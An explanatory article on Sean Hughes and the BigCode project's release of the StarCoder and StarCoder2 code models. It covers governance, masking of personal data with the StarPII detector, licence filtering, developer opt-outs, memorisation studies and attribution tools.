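# Sean Hughes and the responsible release of StarCoder and StarCoder2

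## Sean Hughes, BigCode and the StarCoder models

Sean Hughes is a technology manager who helped run BigCode, a research collaboration on code-writing AI that the software company ServiceNow and the AI company Hugging Face started in September 2022. BigCode built two generations of models, StarCoder (May 2023) and StarCoder2 (February 2024), and let anyone download them. It could not recall the models once people had copies, so it tried to deal with the likely harms beforehand. It masked personal details in the training data, let programmers withdraw their code, attached a licence that forbids certain uses, and kept a public record of its decisions. Hughes is the first author of that record, and most of his documented work for the project concerns law, ethics and governance.

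### Code models and their weights

A code model is a large language model trained mainly on source code. During training, the model receives long stretches of code and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of one). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. After BigCode trained it on a trillion tokens, the first StarCoder model could finish a half-written function or write a short program from an English description. BigCode also trained it to fill a gap in the middle of a file, which is useful because programmers often have code both above and below the cursor.

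StarCoder has 15.5 billion weights, the model's internal numbers. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model privately, study how it works inside, or train it further on other data. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) uses "open-access" for any model whose weights are public. The term covers LLaMA, although Meta restricted distribution of its weights, and a Salesforce code model, although Salesforce did not disclose the Python dataset behind it. BigCode released both the weights and the training data.

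The usual alternative in 2023 was a paid programming interface, or API. A company such as OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and get text back. This lets the company refuse a request, watch for abuse, repair a fault for every customer at once, or switch the model off. A developer who publishes weights loses this control over the copies other people hold. But publishing weights helps outside researchers because, as Li and colleagues point out, API access limits how far they can study a model's safety or inspect its workings.

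### The three worries

BigCode concentrated on three kinds of social impact: consent, privacy and software security. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes all three. It is BigCode's public record of how the project ran and how it decided on data, privacy and release.

Consent is an issue because the models were trained on other people's work. Paid and volunteer programmers had put their code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing software. Many had chosen a permissive licence, which lets others reuse the code with few conditions. But most made that choice before anyone was training large models on public code, and Hughes and colleagues accept that training is a new use of the work, which raises questions about developers' wishes as well as their rights. The law was also unsettled, and by the time StarCoder came out, GitHub was being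 sued over Copilot, its commercial coding assistant.

The privacy worry is more concrete because source files contain names, email addresses and sometimes working passwords. Researchers had shown that earlier code models could, given the right prompts, reproduce private information from their training data. Italian regulators had also temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 over its handling of personal information.

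BigCode grouped two different problems under security. A model may suggest code with a hidden flaw that a well-meaning programmer doesn't notice, or it may write malicious software for someone who asks for it. Better training data might help with the flawed suggestions, but it is less clear that it helps much with deliberate misuse, because much of the knowledge needed to write malware is ordinary programming.

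Each of these problems is harder to fix once the weights are published. If a model served through an API starts to leak a password, its owner can add a filter the same day. BigCode could do little more than correct its own copy and ask everyone else to update, so the project emphasized cleaning the data before training began.

Hughes and colleagues write that concern for social impact sometimes reduced the models' performance, but that new technical and organisational tools more often resolved the conflict between the two. This is the project's own assessment, and its accuracy depends on how well the individual tools worked.

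### How BigCode began and who decided

The idea for BigCode came from Harm de Vries of ServiceNow Research. He admired BigScience, an open collaboration in which hundreds of researchers had built the language model BLOOM, and in Utrecht he discussed the possibility of a similar project for code with Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. The two companies signed a research agreement and announced the project on 26 September 2022. Its original technical goal was a 12-billion-parameter model that would match Codex, OpenAI's code model, which was available to the public only through an API.

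De Vries and Hugging Face's Leandro von Werra jointly led a steering committee, which managed the project and set its research strategy. The core team that supported them initially consisted of Hughes, Raymond Li and Denis Kocetkov from ServiceNow, and Wolf, Loubna Ben Allal and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis from Hugging Face. Most of the work took place in working groups and smaller task forces, which any participant could join. Questions that a group could not settle went to its lead for further discussion, and the steering committee broke ties only as a last resort.

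BigCode was more open to researchers than to the general public. Hughes (2024), in *The future needs open innovation in AI*, describes discussion forums "that anybody can join", but the Governance Card requires participants to have a professional research background and time to commit. Working groups also invited outside experts into particular discussions. A programmer who did no research but whose code was in the training data could ask for that code to be removed, but had no obvious place in the group that designed the removal process.

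On 4 May 2023 the project had 675 participants. Of these, 629 were from the research community. They came from 62 countries, and by far the largest group, 222 people, was in the United States. For early 2024, *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li et al., 2024), the paper on StarCoder2, reports more than 1,100 members, while Hughes reports more than 1,200 as of February.

These figures count people who signed up and show little about who did the work. Hughes and colleagues estimate that staff of the two companies did the work of six full-time employees over the life of the project, and that volunteers did at least as much. On that estimate, the 675 participants together did the work of perhaps a dozen full-time people, or somewhat more.

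ServiceNow and Hugging Face also supplied resources that volunteers could not. ServiceNow collected the raw code, and Hugging Face provided the 512 graphics processors that trained StarCoder. The main training run used 320,256 processor-hours, or about 26 days with every processor running. Although the discussion was open to a large community, the two firms controlled the money and the machines and made the final decisions. That is understandable, since somebody had to pay for the computing, but it qualifies BigCode's description of its governance as open.

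### What Hughes did

Hughes came to BigCode from the business side of technology. According to his biography on the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page, he designed an expert system for servicing cash-handling equipment at De La Rue in 2001, later launched a cloud AI platform at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and worked on ecosystem strategy at Intel before joining ServiceNow.

The same biography credits Hughes with co-founding BigCode. The Governance Card, of which he is the first author, traces the idea to de Vries and Wolf and lists Hughes on the core team. In an interview with the AI Alliance before NeurIPS 2024, he described himself as part of the core team "that started and co-leads" the project. These accounts are compatible if "co-founded" means that he belonged to the group that started BigCode.

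Hughes's clearest responsibility was the Legal, Ethics, Governance Working Group, which he co-led, according to his ServiceNow author page, *Sean Hughes*. Legal and open-source specialists in the group helped BigCode plan how to collect and manage data while copyright and privacy law was still changing. Hughes and Muñoz Ferrandis are the Governance Card's two corresponding authors.

Hughes's part in the models themselves is much harder to isolate. He co-authored both model papers, but the StarCoder paper has 67 authors and the StarCoder2 paper has dozens, so authorship alone does not show who built what. The technical safeguards are best credited to BigCode as a whole.

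Hughes also had a commercial role. His OECD biography, *Sean Hughes*, lists responsibility for bringing ServiceNow's generative AI products to market alongside his work for BigCode. ServiceNow fine-tuned StarCoder models for products it sells, and Hughes says developers became 52% more productive with them. His employer therefore stood to gain from a good code model that it was free to adapt. This interest is relevant when weighing his arguments for openness, though it does not make them wrong.

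Hughes continued to work on open research after StarCoder2. ServiceNow AI Research's list of his publications, *Sean Hughes*, includes BigDocs, a permissively licensed dataset for training models on documents and code, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. He also worked on the Natural Language Interaction Protocol, a common format for messages between AI agents or between an agent and a person. The standards body Ecma International approved it on 10 December 2025 (ServiceNow AI Research, *Ecma TC56 NLIP (Natural Language Interaction Protocol)*, 2025). In June 2025, the AI Alliance, a consortium for open AI development founded by IBM and Meta, put him on the board of its new technology and advocacy association (AI Alliance, 2025).

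His position at the end of 2026 is less certain. ServiceNow's author page, still online in August, gives his title as AI ecosystem director, and in April the AI Alliance listed him as director of ServiceNow's "Open-Science Ecosystem". But in August ServiceNow AI Research's *Meet the team* page did not include him, even under partnerships and ecosystem. He may never have belonged on that list, since the OECD biography calls him only an "extended member" of the research lab. Also in August, the AI Alliance listed only one member of the association's board, Anthony Annunziata of IBM, and by November it listed none. These omissions do not establish that Hughes has left either organisation.

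### How capable the models were

BigCode published The Stack, its dataset of permissively licensed source code, in October 2022. In December it released SantaCoder, a trial model with 1.1 billion parameters that handled three programming languages. StarCoderBase followed on 4 May 2023, with 15.5 billion parameters and training data from more than 80 languages. StarCoder is a version of StarCoderBase trained on a further 35 billion tokens of Python.

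BigCode compared StarCoder with code-cushman-001, the version of Codex that OpenAI sold through its API. The best-known comparison is on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from OpenAI. The model writes the body of a function from a description, and a computer runs the code against tests. StarCoder solved 33.6% of the problems on the first attempt and code-cushman-001 solved 33.5%. One problem is worth about 0.6 percentage points, so this is a tie. StarCoder had extra training on Python, the language HumanEval tests, but Li and colleagues report that StarCoderBase, without that training, also matched or beat code-cushman-001.

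StarCoder failed two problems in three, which put it level with a commercial OpenAI model that observers had linked to GitHub Copilot. It wasn't the best model available, and Li and colleagues say that open-access models were generally weaker than closed ones. The release therefore didn't introduce a new ability. People could already rent a model this capable from OpenAI, but from May 2023 they could have one without a company checking what they did with it.

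BigCode released StarCoder2 in February 2024 in three sizes, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The chipmaker NVIDIA had joined the project to help train it. The new dataset, The Stack v2, drew on the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that preserves source code, and the training set was four times as large as the first StarCoder's. The 3-billion-parameter model matched or surpassed StarCoderBase, which was five times its size and less than a year old.

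StarCoder2's results against rival models were more mixed. The largest StarCoder2 matched or beat Meta's CodeLlama-34B, which is more than twice its size. It did worse than DeepSeekCoder-33B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at completing code in widely used languages, but better on mathematics and on reasoning about what a program will do when it runs. The middle StarCoder2 model did worse than DeepSeek's model of similar size, and Lozhkov and colleagues say they don't know why.

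Those comparisons also show that by early 2024 other developers were publishing the weights of code models as good as BigCode's, or better in some respects. These developers usually did not disclose their training data. Open-access models have since far outperformed both StarCoder generations, and a HumanEval score of 33.6% would be poor for a new code model in 2026.

### Where the safeguards act

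The timing of a safeguard matters a great deal when the weights are public. If BigCode keeps a password out of the training data, no later user can extract it from the model. A tool that checks the model's output runs as separate software, so anyone with the weights can leave it out. A licence comes with the model and binds people legally, but it does not physically stop them from breaking its terms.

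BigCode's main safeguards fall at these stages:

- Before training, BigCode selected code by its licence and honoured opt-outs, which are developers' requests to remove their repositories from future versions of The Stack. It masked personal data and secrets with the help of StarPII, a detection model it trained for the purpose. For StarCoder2 it also removed malicious code.
- At release, it attached the OpenRAIL-M licence, which allows free use and sharing but forbids listed harmful uses. It documented the project in the Governance Card, and for StarCoder2 it published SWHIDs, Software Heritage identifiers that name exactly which files were in the training data.
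- During use, an attribution tool can check whether generated code matches the training data and help find the source. The licence's restrictions continue to apply to whoever runs the model.

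## Finding and masking personal data in the training code

BigCode masked personal data before training because it had no reliable way to remove the data from a trained model. Deleting a file from the dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. Training spreads each file's influence across billions of weights, and Hughes and colleagues describe removing a specific piece of information from those weights as an open technical challenge.

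BigCode had built an early detector for SantaCoder, its small trial model. It combined search patterns (such as an @ sign and a domain for email addresses) with an open-source tool for finding secret keys. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *SantaCoder* that the detector flagged something in 1.2 million of 15.1 million Python files, or about 8%. It did not look for names, usernames or passwords, and in a test on 400 files it found only slightly more than half of the keys. BigCode decided to train a better detector, which required many more labelled examples.

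### Labelling by hand

BigCode hired 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries through Toloka, a platform for small paid online tasks, to mark personal data in about 12,000 code samples. The samples were roughly 50 lines each and covered 31 programming languages. Keys and IP addresses are rare in ordinary code, so BigCode chose 7,100 samples in which the older tools had flagged something. It picked the rest at random so that the labels would not be limited to what those tools could already find. The published version, BigCode's *PII dataset*, has 12,099 samples, and researchers must apply for access.

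The workers marked 22,950 items. For names, emails and usernames, they also noted whether the item was confidential, a dummy value or part of a licence header. Programmers usually put their names in licence headers voluntarily, to get credit for the code, so BigCode thought those names might not need masking.

BigCode set the pay at $7.30 an hour, about the US federal minimum wage. It recruited only in countries where $7.30 bought as much as $16.50 did in the United States, because $16.50 was the highest minimum wage there. The average worker spent 3.1 hours on the project and earned about $27, and Hugging Face paid the workers $39,000 in total. BigCode had also considered annotation companies with salaried staff, but Hughes and colleagues say that most would not give enough information or guarantees about their workers' pay. In a survey, 519 of the workers rated their interest in joining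 another such project at an average of 4.92 out of 5.

BigCode checked 300 files by hand to see how accurate the workers' labels were. For each type of data, it calculated recall, the share of true items the workers found, and precision, the share of flagged items that were right. Recall was 99% for emails, but 85% for IP addresses and 74% for usernames. Precision for keys was 78%, so about one in five of the items marked as keys was something else. Both measures were close to 50% for ID numbers, so BigCode dropped that category.

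### Training the detector

BigCode first trained StarEncoder, a model with about 125 million weights, less than 1% of StarCoder's size. StarEncoder analyses code instead of writing it, and uses the text on both sides of a word to do so. The surrounding lines can help distinguish a password from a harmless checksum when both look like random characters. BigCode trained the model to fill in hidden tokens, which made up 15% of the total, and to judge whether two snippets came from the same document. StarEncoder's own training data contained personal data, and BigCode acknowledges on the model's download page that this may be a privacy concern.

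BigCode then fine-tuned StarEncoder on 7,878 of the examples the workers had labelled and kept another 4,000 for testing. The resulting model, the first version of StarPII, assigned tokens to one of six types: names, emails, keys, passwords, IP addresses and usernames. It found only 53% of the keys in the test, probably because the workers had marked just 308 keys in the whole dataset.

To get more examples, BigCode had two other models label a further 18,000 files. It had trained these models on the 400 files of the SantaCoder test, and it kept only the labels above a confidence threshold. Many of the keys and passwords the models labelled were still false alarms, so BigCode kept only those with a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd" in the 100 characters before them. It trained StarPII on these machine-made labels first and then on the human ones. Recall for keys rose to 81%, and precision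 improved slightly. The added keys all had a word like "auth" nearby, so StarPII may have learned little from them about keys that lack one.

### How accurate it was

Li and colleagues summarise each result with the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For keys, StarPII had a precision of 62.38% and a recall of 80.81%, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.6238 × 0.8081 / (0.6238 + 0.8081) = 0.7041, or 70.41%. Pattern matching had a recall of 49.15% but a precision of only 3.62%, for an F1 of 6.74%. An ordinary average of the two would be 26%, but F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays low when either number is low. For every 100 real keys, StarPII would find 81 and raise about 49 false alarms, while pattern matching would find 49 and raise about 1,300.

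| Type of data | StarPII precision | StarPII recall | StarPII F1 | Workers' recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 97.73% | 98.94% | 98.15% | 99% |
| IP addresses | 90.10% | 93.86% | 91.94% | 85% |
| Names | 86.45% | 97.38% | 91.59% | 89% |
| Passwords | 70.94% | 95.96% | 81.57% | 91% |
| Keys | 62.38% | 80.81% | 70.41% | 91% |
| Usernames | 52.20% | 74.81% | 61.49% | 74% |

(The formula gives 98.33% for emails, so one of the three published email figures is probably slightly off.)

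The Governance Card gives a single F1 of 90% for the whole detector. Weighting each type's F1 by how often the type occurs in the test set gives an average of about 91%, so the 90% may have been calculated this way. But emails and names make up 73% of the items in that set, and keys less than 3%. The single figure is therefore a poor measure of how well the detector finds keys, where a leak could do the most immediate damage.

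Recall matters more than F1 for privacy, because a missed key stays in the training data, while a false alarm only masks a little harmless text. StarPII's recall was good for passwords but lower for keys, of which it missed about one in five.

StarPII's recall figures may be too high, because they measure agreement with workers who made mistakes. The workers found 85% of IP addresses, and StarPII found 94% of the ones they marked. If StarPII also missed everything the workers missed, its true recall would be about 80%.

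The scores also may not hold for other code. Pattern matching had a precision of almost 80% for keys on the 400 SantaCoder files, but less than 4% on the new test. Li and colleagues found that the key-finding tool raised many false alarms in languages such as Go and C#, which the earlier test had barely covered. StarPII's test covered 31 languages, but StarCoder's training data has more than 80. StarPII's scores could also fall in the remaining languages, though probably not as much.

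### Filters and placeholders

Before running StarPII on the full dataset, BigCode added some simple rules to remove common false alarms:

- A name must contain a space, so a first name alone doesn't count.
- A secret must have at least four characters.
- A key must have at least nine characters and look like gibberish.
- An IP address must be valid and public. BigCode also ignored the addresses of popular DNS servers, which are public services that translate website names into IP addresses.

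The Hugging Face discussion *Is there any example code to inference the the-stack dataset with starpii* shows why the rules were useful. A user, Chinglin, asked how to run StarPII, and the reply included a sample of its raw output. StarPII had labelled "John" as a name and part of 196.780.89.78 as an IP address. The rules would discard both labels, the second because no number in such an address can exceed 255.

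BigCode replaced whatever remained with a fixed marker for a name, email, key or password. It replaced each IP address with one of five made-up private addresses of the same format, so the code still looked normal. Here is an invented file:

```
# Copyright 2021 Marta Lindqvist
# Bugs: marta@lindqvist.example, or ask Marta (mlindq)
SERVER   = "93.184.216.34"
PRINTER  = "192.168.0.12"
api_key  = "q7Zr2xVb9KtLw4Mn8sYd"
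password = "tulip-Harbour-58"
door_pin = "931"
recovery = "maple window stone carpet"
```

If StarPII finds everything it should, the training copy looks like this, with capitals for the markers:

```
# Copyright 2021 NAME
# Bugs: EMAIL, or ask Marta (mlindq)
SERVER   = "192.168.3.11"
PRINTER  = "192.168.0.12"
api_key  = "KEY"
password = "PASSWORD"
door_pin = "931"
recovery = "maple window stone carpet"
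```

Marta's name is masked in the copyright line, even though BigCode thought that such names might not need masking. StarPII was poor at telling licence headers from other text, so BigCode stopped distinguishing between them. The printer's address stays because it is private and can't be reached from the internet. The door code stays, as does "Marta" elsewhere, because both are too short for the rules.

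The username "mlindq" also stays. Almost half of the strings that StarPII flagged as usernames were something else, often parts of file paths or decorators (labels that start with @ in Python). Masking those would have damaged working code. The machine-made labels did not help much, so BigCode did not mask usernames.

The recovery phrase is a real secret that could go unmasked. If StarPII labels it as a key, the gibberish rule discards the label because the phrase is made of ordinary words. The API key could also go unmasked, since StarPII misses some keys.

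Some personal data is outside the text of the code files. Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow*, a transparency report on StarCoder, notes that the first part of a repository's name in the dataset can reveal its owner's username. BigCode put the repository name in front of about a fifth of the files during training, so some usernames may have entered the training text that way.

BigCode handled GitHub discussions differently, replacing each participant's username with a number so that the model could still tell who was speaking. It also removed mentions of those usernames from the messages, but the usernames of people who were mentioned and never joined the discussion stayed in the text. For this data, BigCode used StarPII only to find names and relied on search patterns for emails, keys and IP addresses.

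Running StarPII over the whole 815 GB dataset took 800 processor-hours, about 0.25% of the time used for StarCoderBase's main training run. Computing time was therefore not much of an obstacle to masking, and the main expense was getting good labels.

### Reuse in StarCoder2

BigCode used StarPII again for StarCoder2, but applied it unevenly to the new mix of sources. It used the full procedure on code and notebooks. It masked only names, keys and emails in software documentation and mathematical web pages, so passwords and IP addresses stayed. It masked only emails in scientific papers, and nothing in Wikipedia or a group of small maths and coding datasets. These less protected sources supplied about 6% of the largest model's training tokens. They probably contain fewer live passwords than source code, although documentation sometimes includes real credentials by mistake.

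The StarCoder2 paper is unclear about whether BigCode masked usernames in source code. Lozhkov and colleagues list usernames among the data they used StarPII to redact from it, but they also write that they changed neither the model nor the redaction logic from StarCoder, where BigCode had left usernames out of the redaction. Their summary of the processing steps largely resolves this. It lists "StarPII" for source code, but "StarPII + Usernames" for issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and Stack Exchange posts, where BigCode again replaced participants' usernames with numbers. Most likely, StarPII could still label usernames, since they were one of its six types, but BigCode ignored those labels and left usernames in source code unmasked.

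Lozhkov and colleagues give no new accuracy scores in their account of the masking. The largest StarCoder2 model trained on 619 programming languages, so most of the languages StarPII now processed had not been covered by its original test. This is less serious than it sounds, because the most popular languages supplied most of the code.

### Did masking reduce leakage?

BigCode's two model papers don't establish whether the models repeat personal data. Li and colleagues tested StarCoder for insecure code, social bias and toxic language, but they report no test for this, and the benchmarks that Lozhkov and colleagues list for StarCoder2 don't include one either.

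The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on masked code and one on unmasked code, and compare what they reproduce. BigCode could have done this on a small scale. It trained several small models for SantaCoder to compare ways of filtering the data, and each run took about three days. But Ben Allal and colleagues used masked code in all of those experiments.

Outside researchers have since shown that StarCoder2 can repeat a good deal of its training data. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, took 1,000 passages of Java from The Stack v2. They gave the model the start of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The largest StarCoder2 model did so for 54.9% of the passages and the smallest for 48.3%. After they fine-tuned the largest model on other Java code, the figure fell to 23.5%.

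Models memorise repeated text much more readily, and Salerno and colleagues chose passages with more than three duplicates in the training data, so their results don't show that StarCoder2 has memorised half of that data. Some Java is also easy to guess. When given shorter beginnings, the largest model completed 45.5% of the passages from its training data, but it also completed 30% of passages from files chosen because they were not in The Stack. The researchers suggest that standard licence text and Java's repetitive structure explain much of this. However, a model that produces a random password exactly has almost certainly memorised it.

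The finding most relevant to masking is that the model had memorised "numerous examples of names, emails, and GitHub links", which Salerno and colleagues came across while sorting the passages by type. This suggests that some names and emails got past StarPII, but the researchers don't say how many there were or whether any were private. Many of the names may be credits that their owners wanted people to see, since the largest model reproduced about three quarters of the passages that consisted mainly of licence text. The study also had no model trained on unmasked code, so it can't show how much StarPII reduced the leakage.

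Masking very likely helped, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

Li and colleagues warn that StarCoder "may still produce PII" and that StarPII's accuracy may vary between languages and types of data. StarCoder's licence forbids generating personal data in order to harm people. Newer detectors come with similar warnings. NVIDIA recommends validation and human review for high-stakes uses of *gliner PII* (2025), its general-purpose detector, which is more than four times the size of StarEncoder.

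Lozhkov and colleagues advise anyone who builds on StarCoder2 to add their own scanning and filtering for personal data. This is especially important for companies that fine-tune the model on their own code, because BigCode never masked the personal data in that code. After Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned the largest StarCoder2 model, it could complete 88.8% of the passages that occurred more than three times in the fine-tuning data.

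## Choosing the training code and tracing what the model writes

Besides masking personal data in the training files, BigCode had to decide whose files to use. That choice also affects people who use the models. If a model repeats someone's function, the user has to find out where it came from to follow its licence.

### Licences in The Stack v1

ServiceNow took the names of 220.9 million GitHub repositories from a public log of activity on the site and managed to download 137.4 million of them. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how BigCode then worked out the licences. Hughes is one of the paper's 13 authors.

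The log recorded a licence for 26.4 million repositories whose owners had set one through GitHub's website. BigCode ran a detection program on the rest, which looks for files that might contain a licence and identifies the most likely licence for each. BigCode accepted a repository only if the most likely licence for every such file was permissive. The program found no licence for more than 80% of repositories, and BigCode left those out of v1. About a tenth of the code in 30 popular languages remained.

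BigCode excluded copyleft code because supporters of copyleft had objected most strongly to training on their work. They argued that a model and its output must follow the licences of the training data. The first version of the dataset still contained some code under weaker copyleft licences, which BigCode had wrongly classed as permissive. BigCode removed that code and adopted a list of 193 licences based on the classifications of the Blue Oak Council, a non-profit.

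If a file appeared in several repositories, BigCode kept it as long as one of them had a permissive licence. A copyleft file that someone had wrongly copied into a permissively licensed project could therefore enter The Stack with the wrong licence attached.

Using only permissively licensed code made the models somewhat worse. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on Python code and gave them 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. A model trained on code under any licence solved 44% of the problems, and one trained only on permissively licensed code solved 37%. The permissive model still matched an OpenAI model of similar size, but only because BigCode had removed near-duplicate files from the training data. Without that step, it solved 27%.

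### Did BigCode exclude attribution clauses?

An attribution clause requires people who reuse code to credit its author. Hughes and colleagues write in the Governance Card that BigCode kept only licences without such a clause, because it could not guarantee that a model would give credit. But they also write that anyone who downloads The Stack must obey the original licences, "including attribution clauses when required". This second statement would be largely unnecessary if BigCode had kept only licences without attribution clauses.

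The original paper shows that the first statement is wrong. Kocetkov and colleagues accept CC-BY-4.0, in which "BY" stands for attribution, and BSD-3-Clause-Attribution. More importantly, they accept the MIT licence, which requires copies to keep the author's copyright notice and covers more than half of the repositories for which BigCode found a licence. The most common licences without such a condition, the Unlicense and CC0, cover about 0.5% of all the repositories, so BigCode could hardly have built a large dataset from them.

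Hughes signed both documents. The mistake matters because users still have to rely on the search tools to deal with attribution, while the Governance Card makes it look as if BigCode avoided that problem when it chose the data.

### Files with no licence in v2

For The Stack v2, BigCode used the copies of GitHub repositories in the Software Heritage archive. It had no licence on record for 96.93% of the repositories, so it again used a detection program, this time assigning licences to individual files. The program searched files with names such as LICENSE or README for licence text. BigCode then applied any licence the program found to all files under the same folder path, and sorted files into permissive, non-permissive and unlicensed.

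BigCode kept unlicensed files as well as permissively licensed ones. Lozhkov and colleagues say they excluded code under commercial licences because its creators did not intend it for commercial use, and copyleft code because they were unsure how its community felt about training and there was relatively little of it. They give no comparable reason for including unlicensed code. They probably did so for quantity, since BigCode had found no licence for most of GitHub when building v1.

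The obvious objection to including files with no licence is that a missing licence doesn't give anyone permission to use them. In most countries, copyright protects code as soon as someone writes it, and other people need the owner's permission to copy it unless an exception applies. Publishing code on GitHub lets others view it there, but doesn't give them a general right to reuse it. Some of these files probably do have a licence that the program missed, but BigCode couldn't know which licence it was.

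BigCode's policy is hard to defend on grounds of consent. It used code with no licence, whose authors had given no permission at all, but left out copyleft code, whose authors allow reuse on certain conditions, because it was unsure of their wishes.

The best defence of training on unlicensed code is that training may not require permission. Some legal scholars argue that fair use covers it in the United States, and European law has exceptions for text and data mining. If they are right, BigCode's licence filter was a courtesy to developers, and training on the unlicensed files was as lawful as training on the others. But this argument doesn't help a programmer whose model reproduces a training file. If the file has an MIT licence, the programmer can include the author's notice. If it has no licence, there are no terms to follow, and the safe choices are to ask the author for permission or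 write different code.

### Opting out

In November 2022 BigCode released "Am I in The Stack", a website where developers enter a GitHub username and see which of their repositories are in the dataset. To opt out, developers originally had to fill in a form, accept an invitation to a private repository and post a request there, which BigCode checked by hand. BigCode later reduced this to two clicks for anyone logged in to GitHub. It could then approve requests automatically by comparing the requester's username with the repository owner's. BigCode kept a record of the requests to keep the code out of future versions of the dataset.

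Few people opted out. Li and colleagues report that 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode announced its plans on X and set an opt-out deadline of 20 November 2023. It then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, which took 22,066 files out of the source code. The largest model's training set had more than 528 million code files, so BigCode removed about one file in 24,000.

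These numbers don't show whether most developers agreed to the training or had never heard of it. In early 2023, BigCode asked 50 people, mainly from North America and Europe, for their views in interviews and workshops. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. They thought it was better to know about the training and have a choice. But BigCode recruited them through the Alan Turing Institute, its open research community and two public workshops on data, so they were probably more interested in open science than the average programmer. They were also discussing permissively licensed code, so their answers are little evidence of how developers view the use of the unlicensed files that BigCode added later.

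The people who opted out gave various reasons. Some thought BigCode should ask for permission first, or that using their code without payment was unfair. Others worried that someone might trace faulty generated code back to them and hold them liable. Some had personal data in their code, and some thought their code was too poor to train on.

The opt-out has several weaknesses:

- Permissive and copyleft licences both let people copy a project into their own repositories. If the original author opts out, those copies can stay in the dataset.
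- Only the owner of a repository can remove it. Someone who contributed to another person's project has no say.
- An opt-out comes too late for models that have already trained on the code.
- For StarCoder2, BigCode did not apply opt-outs to several sources outside the main code dataset, including software documentation and Stack Exchange posts.

Other developers' models are also affected. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls The Stack family the most influential resource for pre-training code models. People had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by May 2023. The dataset's terms require users to switch to the newest usable version, which would remove the opted-out code from their copies too, but BigCode can't easily check that they do.

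An opt-in system would have avoided most of these problems, but it would have produced a far smaller dataset because most developers would never have seen the request.

### Checking for copied strings

BigCode's attribution tools work in two stages. A fast check shows whether generated text probably matches the training data, and a slower search looks for the source. BigCode built both into a demonstration extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension could highlight matching text as a programmer worked.

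The fast check uses a design that *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposed for recording what is in a training set. It relies on a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, the program calculates its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the string was never added. If they are all 1, it probably was, although other strings may have set the same bits by chance.

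The standard estimate of the false-positive rate is:

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Here m is the number of bits, n is the number of stored strings and k is the number of hash functions. The term e^(−kn/m) is the chance that a given bit is still 0. Marone and Van Durme use about 14 bits per string. With ten hash functions, for example, the rate would be (1 − e^(−10/14))^10, or about 0.0012. They aimed for 1 in 1,000 and measured 7 in 10,000 when they tested a similar filter on newspaper articles published after the filter's data was collected.

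To save space, BigCode's filter for StarCoder stores only non-overlapping strings of 50 characters, so it stores characters 1 to 50 of a text, then 51 to 100, and so on. The filter takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the training data. When someone checks generated code, the program looks up every possible run of 50 characters in it.

This is why the filter misses short copies. A copied passage of at least 99 characters always contains one complete stored string, wherever the passage began in the original. A passage of 70 characters contains one in only 21 of the 50 possible alignments, so the filter has a 42% chance of finding it. The filter can't find copies shorter than 50 characters.

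Suppose that StarCoder writes this invented function:

```
def wrap_degrees(angle):
    """Map an angle to the range -180 to 180."""
    angle = angle % 360
    if angle > 180:
        angle = angle - 360
    return angle
```

The filter ignores differences in indentation. If each run of spaces or line breaks counts as one character, the function has 138 characters and the program looks up 89 strings. If the function is an exact copy, one or two of those strings will match. When two matches start exactly 50 characters apart, the program joins them and reports a copied passage of 100 characters.

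A single match is weaker evidence than two matches exactly 50 characters apart. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a completely original function of this length has about an 8.5% chance of producing at least one false match, but only about a 1 in 26,000 chance of producing two exactly 50 characters apart.

Suppose that StarCoder copied the function but renamed the variable "angle" to "deg" and left the description alone. The longest unchanged stretch is 48 characters, so the filter finds nothing. Marone and Van Durme report perfect precision and recall in a small test of their method, but the test used exact passages, so it doesn't show how well the method works on edited ones. They also acknowledge that people could use such a tool to disguise copying by changing the text until the matches disappear.

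### Searching for the source

The full-text search can find the renamed copy. It splits text into overlapping pieces of three characters, such as "wra", "rap" and "ap_", and looks for files that share many of them. It ranks the files with BM25, a common search formula. A file's score is the sum, over all the pieces in the query, of:

IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

In this formula, f is the number of times the piece occurs in the file, L is the length of the file and Lavg is the average length. The usual settings are k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. IDF gives more weight to rare pieces:

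IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of files and n is the number that contain the piece. In a collection of a million files, a piece found in half has an IDF of 0.69, and a piece found in 1,000 has an IDF of 6.9. An unusual piece of a function's name therefore counts about ten times as much as a piece of a common word like "return". Each repetition adds less than the one before, so in a file of average length, ten occurrences of a piece count about twice as much as one. Longer files get a lower score for the same number of occurrences, because they are more likely to contain a given piece by chance.

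BigCode also made each file's username and licence searchable, so a user can limit a search to one developer's code or to files with a certain licence. In the invented case, the top result might be angles.py, an MIT-licensed file in the repository mlindq/compass. The user compares the two functions and sees that only the variable name differs. To follow the licence, the user adds the copyright notice and licence text to the new program. The notice should come from the original repository, because BigCode masked names in the training files.

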